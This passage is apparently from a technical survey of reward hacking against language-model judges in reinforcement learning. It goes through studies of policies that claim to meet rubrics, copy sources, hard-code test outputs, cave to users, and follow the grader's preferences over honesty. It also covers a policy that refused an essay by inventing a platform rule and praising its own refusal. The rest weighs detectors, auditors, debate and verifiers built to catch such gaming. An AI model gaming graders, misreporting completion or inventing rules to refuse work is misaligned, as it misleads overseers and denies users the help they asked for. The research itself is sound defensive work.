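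Unlike Wahi's optimiser, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, but it can produce similar behaviour. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly wrote that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. The judge could give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had the judge regrade the answers under a stricter prompt, which required it to quote supporting text for each point of content it credited and not to give credit just for a claim to meet the rubric.

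The model was answering written requests, not acting as an agent. But an agent's report that it has finished a task is the same sort of claim, and judges of agents often show leniency bias by accepting it.

### Copying the source

Some judges grade answers without a reference answer. When a model answers from retrieved documents, such a judge typically checks whether the documents support the answer. The model can easily pass this check by copying a passage from the documents, even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

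In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained policies on easily computed measures of word overlap, which stand in for the criteria language-model judges use, rather than on a judge's score. The policies copied heavily, even when the source was a paper published after the model's training data ended, so they weren't reciting memorised text.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so a copied passage with no answer was marked wrong. If a policy answered first and then copied, its answer still counted. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from missing answers and doesn't necessarily reflect a loss of medical knowledge.

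Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.74). The estimate is rough because there were so few policies, and a standard 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to −0.3. But some policies gamed the grader by repeating the question in a marked part of the output, and their accuracy stayed the same.

Nagori tried to discourage gaming with a format penalty that levelled off at a maximum, but this made the copying worse. The policies' copy rate reached 0.99, compared with 0.27 with only a cleaning step. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) similarly finds that common defences against copying in long answers only move the problem elsewhere.

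The judge's average score could also hide the damage, because it leaves out answers the judge failed to score. RAGAS Faithfulness, which scores how well the sources support an answer, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions.

These results show that a policy can learn to satisfy a judge it has never trained against if the training reward shares the judge's weakness. Since the judge wasn't the reward, we can't infer from them how quickly a policy trained against the judge would learn to copy.

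### Learning to follow the grader

In most of the cases so far, a policy learned a habit that one grader happened to reward. More generally, a model could learn to work out what any grader rewards and then produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

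Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model optimising for the grader's approval and one optimising for the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate the two, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in an invented world where an automatic code grader rewards one style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

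Let f be a feature such as double quotation marks, and let R be the share of programs that have it. The measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f).

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers usually convert both shares to log-odds so that they can still detect changes in features that are already very common or very rare. The test has to describe opposing preferences because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it.

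To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming evaluations, rose during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

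In one test of honesty, the model had promised not to do something but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other preferred that the model complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
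|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's 87% rate is close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its good conduct in that condition seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate, probably because they drew its attention to honesty in general.

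Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. This suggests that learning to exploit one judge might also make a policy more responsive to others, which none of the earlier cases could show.

The experiment is limited evidence about judges, because the invented documents describe an automatic grader for code and no judge model supplied the reward. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they don't describe the released model. The researchers also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. It is unclear whether a small desktop agent could form detailed beliefs about its grader, but it can still learn the judge's preferences by trial and error.

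### No reported case in LiteGUI

Wu and colleagues report no case of the policy exploiting LiteGUI's plan score, but they acknowledge that their agreement study can't rule it out. Benchmark success rates could also improve while a bad habit became more common in the plans. The judge's criteria allow several of the behaviours above. A policy could add false ticks, or it could make a plan seem grounded by copying labels from the screenshot without choosing a useful next step.

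## Measuring the gap between judge score and real performance

If LiteGUI's policy learned to add false ticks, its training reward would rise. To notice the problem, a trainer has to record the judge's approval separately from the agent's work, and check the work with something that isn't used in the reward.

### What to log

The composite reward adds together the action match, the judge's score and the format score, so the trainer should log each one separately. The judge's acceptance rate, such as the share of plans it scores at 0.8 or higher, is also useful. The most important measurement is a *gold check*, a more trustworthy evaluation that the trainer keeps out of the reward and runs on held-out tasks.

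The table shows an invented run with LiteGUI's weights.

| | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action match | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Judge score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Format and length | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Composite reward | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Plans the judge accepts | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Plans people rate good | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| Held-out tasks completed | 12% | 15% | 10% |

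Between steps 200 and 400, the composite reward rises by 0.032 while task success falls by a third. The judge's term adds 0.054 and format adds 0.002, but a drop in action match subtracts 0.024. By the end, the judge accepts 88% of plans and people rate only 42% good, so at least 46% of all plans are bad but accepted by the judge. Choosing a checkpoint by composite reward alone would mean keeping the last one, even though the one at step 200 does better on the gold check.

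Separate logs are not enough, because the judge's term also rose in the first 200 steps, when the plans really did improve. Moya and colleagues proved that no record of the judge's verdicts can show whether the plans improved.

The gold check also needs enough tasks. If the run above had 200 held-out tasks, the fall from 15% to 10% would be a drop from 30 successes to 20, which could easily be chance. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500. At a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points with 36 samples and 4 points with 500.

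*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap for a policy whose judge grades answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to questions unlike those in training. The paper tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. It also tracks the training reward, because a remedy might narrow the gap simply by slowing all learning.

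### A panel of judges from other families

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge's scores with those of three stronger judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in the runs with a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B in the runs with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. Since the answers and rubrics were the same for every judge, any gap between the scores came from the judges.

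Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

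The rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned new ways to exploit the judge. Once a policy stops improving, it deserves few new credits, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, is therefore an important check. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

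Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the rate a cautious estimate. If each judge independently catches 80% of undeserved credits, all three catch the same one only 51% of the time (0.8 cubed). The panel misses more cases if it shares the training judge's weaknesses, because one judge making the same mistake is enough to hide a case. Judges from different families can share weaknesses, as Zhou's Gemma and Qwen judges did. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that comparison can't rule out errors that all the models share.

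Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. If a false tick in a LiteGUI plan led the judge to infer a completed step that the screenshot didn't show, the judge would be making the second kind of mistake.

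### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

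On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Language models also produced the verdicts made without a rubric, so some of the difference may reflect those models' bias toward short answers.

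The same comparison would be useful for LiteGUI. A plan can meet all four of the prompt's criteria and still fail, so a stronger judge with the same prompt might also give high scores to plans that fail. In that case, using a better judge wouldn't solve the problem.

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write ten answers to each test question, and calculate

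Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)],

where each log-probability is an average per token. A value near zero means that the policy already answers as though it had read the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward rose almost to the end.

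A trainer could use this *self-internalization gap* to decide when to stop, but not to detect a bad rubric. In the strong medical run, Δ kept improving even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers. Each setting also had only one training run.

### Planting a bias to test the detectors

A reward-hacking detector is hard to test without knowing when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias in the reward. One judge grades the answer normally. A second judge checks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and the trainer adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present. The difference between the rewards with and without this bonus is exactly how much the policy gains from the planted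 bias.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, and hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the first step at which both the reward gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature exceeded preset thresholds. Because the thresholds were arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common onset step.

The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last two columns show the onset of hacking according to two detectors.

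| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
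| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature correlated with good work. Ordinary learning probably makes such a feature more common before the policy begins to exploit it. For LiteGUI, confident ticks would therefore be a greater early risk if plans with many ticks also tended to have correct actions. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, though it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

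The reasoning monitor, a language model that reads the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed half the cases and raised one alarm 146 steps early. Giving it the reward scores didn't help. The detection agent did much better because it compares answers from early and late in training, forms a guess about what has changed, and narrows down when the change happened. This comparison can reveal a steady increase in answers that end with a blessing, even though any one of them would look harmless. The agent needs only the prompts, outputs, rubrics and scores, which most trainers already store.

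All six test runs contained hacking, so this comparison gives no false-alarm rate. The planted biases were also simple, and each run had only one. The "clean" reward comes from Qwen3.5-27B, and this design cannot detect that model's own unplanned biases.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks whether a high score depends on presentation. The tester rewrites an output five times with a different form but the same meaning, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Five more versions keep the form and change the content. The test statistic is

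G = Δ_form / (Δ_form + Δ_content + ε),

where each Δ is the average fall in the judge's score and ε is a tiny constant. A value above 0.6 suggests that the score depends mostly on form. In one of their examples of honest improvement, the falls are 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In an example of gaming, they are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives 1.63. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither change raises the score.

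They report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for six detectors combined, on 2,156 episodes from 15 reinforcement-learning environments, such as Atari games. For language models, they report a combined precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%. But those figures are identical to the ones for the best of the eight pairs of task and judge, and their ablation gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. About 21% of the reinforcement-learning episodes contained hacking, so the reported rates imply false alarms on about 6% of honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes contained hacking, only about 21% of the same detectors' alarms would be correct. A trainer who wants an early warning will usually need to detect hacking while it is still rare.

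The stress test alone catches only 12% to 18% of tricks that still work after a change of form, such as invented citations or confident falsehoods. Akter and colleagues catch about 70% of these by tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. In one run, that correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61. They write that the system needs human labels only for calibration, but tracking the correlation requires new human ratings as the policy changes. When an alarm triggered a response, such as a format penalty or a switch of judge, people preferred the trained model in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%.

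Rewording would probably leave a false tick in place too, because the tick is a claim about the screen. A better test for LiteGUI would be to take an accurate plan, tick a step that the agent hasn't done, and see whether the score falls below 0.5, as one line of the judge's prompt requires. This takes almost no effort, but it finds only the flaws that the tester thinks to insert.

### Looking inside the reward model

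In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for hacking in the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before its final score. They train two models against each other. The Hacker learns to write answers that earn a high reward and escape detection. The Auditor, a small network that receives only the activations, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers.

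The Auditor assessed 500 good answers and 500 exploits with nearly equal rewards. The average probability it assigned to an answer being genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. For GPT-4, which read only the text, the averages were 0.78 and 0.34. So the activations contain information about exploitation that the final score leaves out.

In a second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

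reward × Aᵞ,

where A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine and γ (2 or 3) sets how severely to cut the reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means tricks such as writing the expected test outputs into a program.

| | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL, retrained reward model | RL with Auditor |
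|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Problems solved, held-out tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added and barely reduced helpfulness. It also worked better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. Code gaming fell by two-thirds but was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

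The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Its average AUC is 0.82, but Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4% to 9%, which would require an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same data. The error rates must therefore come from an easier test. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length did little better than chance at detecting code gaming, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55, so a trainer would need examples of each broad type of exploit.

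This method requires access to the grader's internals, which a local judge provides and a hosted one usually doesn't. Beigi and colleagues used scalar reward models, and nobody has shown that the method works for a prompted judge such as LiteGUI's. Once the Auditor affects the reward, the policy can learn to fool it as well, so the trainer still needs a separate gold check.

### Benchmarks that also use a judge

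A benchmark graded by a language model may reward the same habits as the training judge. In CHERRL, training with the bonus for self-praise lowered Qwen3-4B's score on IFBench, which tests instructions that a program can verify, from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The policy trained without any planted bias scored 33.3 on IFBench but only 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so a trainer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the hacked policy. Model grading can still reveal the damage, as it did on WritingBench, where the hacked policy scored lower than the clean one.

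Results on LiteGUI's two live benchmarks diverge in a similar way. When Wu and colleagues trained the distilled 2B model with single-solution matching and the judge's plan score, success rose by about 3 points on Lite-Bench, which GPT-5.4 grades, but fell by about 3 points on OSWorld, which is graded by scripts. Adding the plan score to the same training raised success by 6.26 points on Lite-Bench and 1.57 on OSWorld.

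This doesn't prove that the policy over-optimised GPT-5.4's verdicts. Some Lite-Bench tasks follow the same workflows as training examples with different files or names, so a policy could improve on Lite-Bench and get worse elsewhere. Scripts could settle part of the question, because Lite-Bench has 47 file tasks and a script can easily check whether a folder exists or a file has moved. If these checks showed that GPT-5.4 passed more failed attempts after training than before, its verdicts would no longer be a fair comparison.

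### Do LiteGUI's plan scores still track success?

The most direct test would have the training judge score every plan in the five OSWorld runs that Wu and colleagues already perform for each model. For each task with both successes and failures, the trainer would then count how often a successful attempt had a higher average plan score than a failed one. Comparing attempts at the same task matters because easy tasks tend to produce both better plans and more successes. If the successful attempt had the higher score 75% of the time before GRPO and 55% afterwards, the score would have lost most of its connection with success, even if the average score had risen.

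This would take little compute. One logged run of the 30B model contains 4,603 steps, so five runs would need about 23,000 grades, roughly 2% of the number used in training. The main difficulty is that the 2B model fails most OSWorld tasks every time, so those tasks provide no comparison. The 30B model, or easier tasks with scripted checks, would give more information.

People would also have to grade plans, because a good plan can still fail if a click is badly aimed. On LiteGUI's calibration set, about 19% of the plans that the judge accepted were bad. A trainer could draw 200 accepted plans from the distilled policy and 200 from the final one, and show them to annotators with the screenshots but without saying which policy produced them. If the share of bad plans rose from 19% to 30%, the difference would be about two and a half times the standard error, so this sample would probably detect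 it. At two minutes per plan, grading would take about 13 hours, compared with the roughly 120 hours that Wu and colleagues spent verifying alternative actions.

Both samples should come from live runs as well as recorded screens, because the policy reads its own earlier ticks only in live runs. The policy trained without the plan score is a useful control. If the judge scored its plans much lower than those of the full LiteGUI policy but people rated the two sets equally good, training on the plan score would have raised the judge's scores without improving the plans.

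## Building judges that are harder to satisfy wrongly

If people graded LiteGUI's plans from late in training and found that the judge was accepting more bad ones, the trainer could try to build a better judge. Researchers have let judges reason before scoring, given them an opponent's criticism or better evidence, and retrained them on their mistakes. Several of these studies measure only the new judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. Using the judge as a reward is a harder test, because a policy in training keeps producing outputs outside that set.

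### Letting the judge reason first

LiteGUI's judge gives a score and no reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model, here gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge instead of people. They had it score about 164,000 answers to ordinary requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

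The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO. Their GRPO reward was 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the predicted score, so an exact match received 1 and an error of nine points received 0.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Almost every policy ended with nearly the maximum reward from its own judge. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got lower scores from the gold judge, and using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the fall. Policies trained against distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept getting higher scores from the gold judge.

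The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) with what happened afterwards.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 85.9 | Rises |
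| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 89.3 | Rises |

A trainer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the 14B model with rubrics, which the policies hacked. The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than a point, yet training against them had opposite results.

Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens before scoring led to worse hacking than judges that wrote 200, and judges that wrote 982 gave the best results. At that length, LiteGUI's 1.1 million grades would require about 1.1 billion tokens of reasoning.

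### When the gold judge is fooled too

The rising gold scores did not mean that the answers were improving. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, claiming that a platform rule banned essays. It then marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. It also wrote out the supposed rule, which forbade exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge accepted the supposed rule and the praise, and gave the answer a 9.

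Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against it, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing tasks, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a baseline's, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86.2% on them with similar tricks. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

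The training and gold scores rose together as the policy learned to refuse to write essays, as they would have if its answers had improved. A trainer who chose the checkpoint with the best gold score would have kept that policy, which is a serious problem for a gold check that relies on a stronger model.

Some of this may have happened because the small judge copied the gold judge's reasoning. A small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn to accept the same bad arguments, so a model that fools one would also fool the other. But this can't explain GPT-4.1's mistakes, so choosing an unrelated gold judge wouldn't fully solve the problem. OSWorld's scripts are safer because they check whether a folder exists, and an agent can't pass by merely claiming that it does. Reading a few outputs would also have exposed the invented policy immediately.

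Letting a judge reason before its verdict doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini judge that could reason first, and a policy trained only on its scores still learned to impersonate the judge.

### Giving the judge an opponent's argument

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got better results from the same judge by adding a debate. They trained one model to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Each player also does some reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

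The judge gives eight independent verdicts. Alice's reward is the share that favour Alice, and Bob's is the remainder. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Bob can therefore gain by pointing out a mistake the judge would otherwise miss. In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that only Alice's first answer matters after training; Bob is there to make the reward more accurate.

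With debate, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge read only Alice's solution. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, but fell when the judge read only Alice's solution. This stability is more useful than the higher peak, because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

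Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and about half of each batch trained Bob. Both changes would delay hacking as well as learning. A run without Bob at the lower learning rate would help separate the effects.

In the runs with a weakened judge, which could not reason before judging, accuracy held up best when Alice could answer Bob's critique, less well with the critique alone, and worst with no debate. With the stronger judge, Alice's reply made no difference.

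Bob can hack the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless the trainer restricts the players. They also discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob increasingly misled the judge with spurious critiques.

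In preliminary runs where the critic, Bob, was a frozen model, debate gave no better results than no debate. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions, Bob learned to classify them accurately but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict.

All of this evidence comes from competition mathematics, where a false argument is often easier to refute than on a task with no clear answer. Debate also takes more training steps. In LiteGUI, Bob could write, "The plan marks 'create a new folder' as done, but the file manager shows no such folder", and the judge could check the screenshot. But Bob could also claim that a visible folder was missing. A judge that gives more weight to text than to screenshots, as Sun and colleagues found many do, might accept this false claim.

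### Choosing the evidence for each criterion

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which grades finished attempts at web tasks. A language model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes the criteria and grades the attempt in a single step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did.

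The criteria must not overlap, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake. They also must not add requirements that the user didn't set. For the folder task, requiring Reports to be on the desktop would be wrong unless the user had asked for that.

The verifier then scores each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. A screenshot from step 4 that shows a wrong date can therefore count against an agent that finished at step 60. The verifier grades the criteria once from the list of actions and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claimed. In another pass, it checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.

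The judge returns two results. The *process score* is the number of points earned divided by the number available, and the *outcome* is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with human labels on 140 attempts that they labelled in-house and 106 that outside annotators labelled. They also ran two older systems, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, each with its original model and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. All figures are percentages.

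| Judge | Failures accepted, in-house | Successes rejected, in-house | Failures accepted, outside | Successes rejected, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, original model | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Much of the fall in accepted failures came from the newer model, which also made the older judges reject more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than either older judge, but on the outside set it rejected slightly more successes than WebJudge and many more than WebVoyager.

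The 8% figure is a better guide than the 1%, which comes from the in-house set that Rosset and colleagues used while developing the verifier. They credit the verifier's advantage to the way it selects screenshots, but they also estimate that better criteria produced about half the improvement in agreement during development. The comparison in the table changes both the screenshot selection and the criteria, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

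People miss failures too. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier only on finished attempts. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a use closer to training, in which the process score determines whether an attempt on a live website is correct enough to serve as a training example. Using the same score as a reinforcement-learning reward would be riskier, because a blocked agent can get full marks for process, so a policy might learn to choose websites that block it.

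### Inspecting the machine after the attempt

Screenshots can miss things that matter, such as whether the agent saved a document that looks finished. *OpenComputer* (2026) therefore pairs each application with a program that reads the application's internal state inside the test machine. On synthetic websites, *Fara-1.5* compares the database before and after an attempt and has a language model decide whether the changes are exactly those the task required.

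*VeriCUA* describes a more general verifier, which chooses what to inspect for each task. When the agent finishes, the verifier looks at the applications, folders and databases on the machine, lists the requirements, and chooses checks for each one. It can take a new screenshot, read a file or query a database, and it uses the result of each check to choose the next. It can't change anything on the machine.

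The verifier's rules for evidence separate what the agent *asserted* from what a check *attested*. If the agent says it saved a note, the verifier may use that statement to decide where to look, but only an observation, such as the saved file, can confirm the requirement. The verifier needs one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement and two separate checks to refute it. If the evidence is insufficient for either, the verifier abstains, which counts as a rejection in the experiments.

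The researchers tested the judge on live machines, using each benchmark's own scripts as the reference, and compared it with two other judges. One saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other wrote a checking script for each task without first exploring the machine. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | Final screenshot | Generated script | *VeriCUA* |
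|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld: accepted, of 41 failures | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| AndroidWorld: rejected, of 33 successes | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| OSWorld: accepted, of 201 failures | 56 | 52 | 28 |
| OSWorld: rejected, of 160 successes | 40 | 35 | 46 |
| ScienceBoard: accepted, of 129 failures | 32 | 28 | 7 |
| ScienceBoard: rejected, of 40 successes | 16 | 11 | 16 |

The new verifier accepted the fewest failures on every benchmark, though a judge that sees only the final screenshot is a weak baseline. About 18 of its 28 apparent false positives on OSWorld were attempts that the official script had wrongly marked as failures. In one AndroidWorld attempt, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Both rival judges passed the attempt, but the new verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

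Access to files and databases mainly helped the verifier recognise successes. On AndroidWorld, this access raised the share of attempts on which it reached a verdict from 45% to 82%, and the share of successes it recognised from 58% to 88%. It accepted 3 of the 41 failures with or without the access, probably because the strict rules for evidence kept false positives low in both cases.

The advantage was much smaller on recordings, where the verifier has no machine to inspect. On the full OSReward set, the verifier was 87.2% accurate, and a single call to the same Gemini model was 87.0% accurate. On the hard subset, the verifier raised accuracy over the single call from 57.0% to 70.4%, but raised the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures only from 65.2% to 68.3%. Most of the hard attempts are failures, so much of the gain in accuracy came from stricter judging.

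These experiments graded finished attempts and did not use the verdicts to train a policy. Each live check took about 97 seconds. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, would need 51,200 grades. Checking those attempts one at a time would take almost 1,400 hours, so training would require many machines in parallel.

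In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a policy with verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked the results in a database. Claude looked at each screenshot, decided whether the task was complete and recommended the next action. On a copy of LinkedIn, the trained agent completed the task in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 of 15 before training. The database check did not use Claude's verdicts, so satisfying Claude without completing the task could not have produced that gain.

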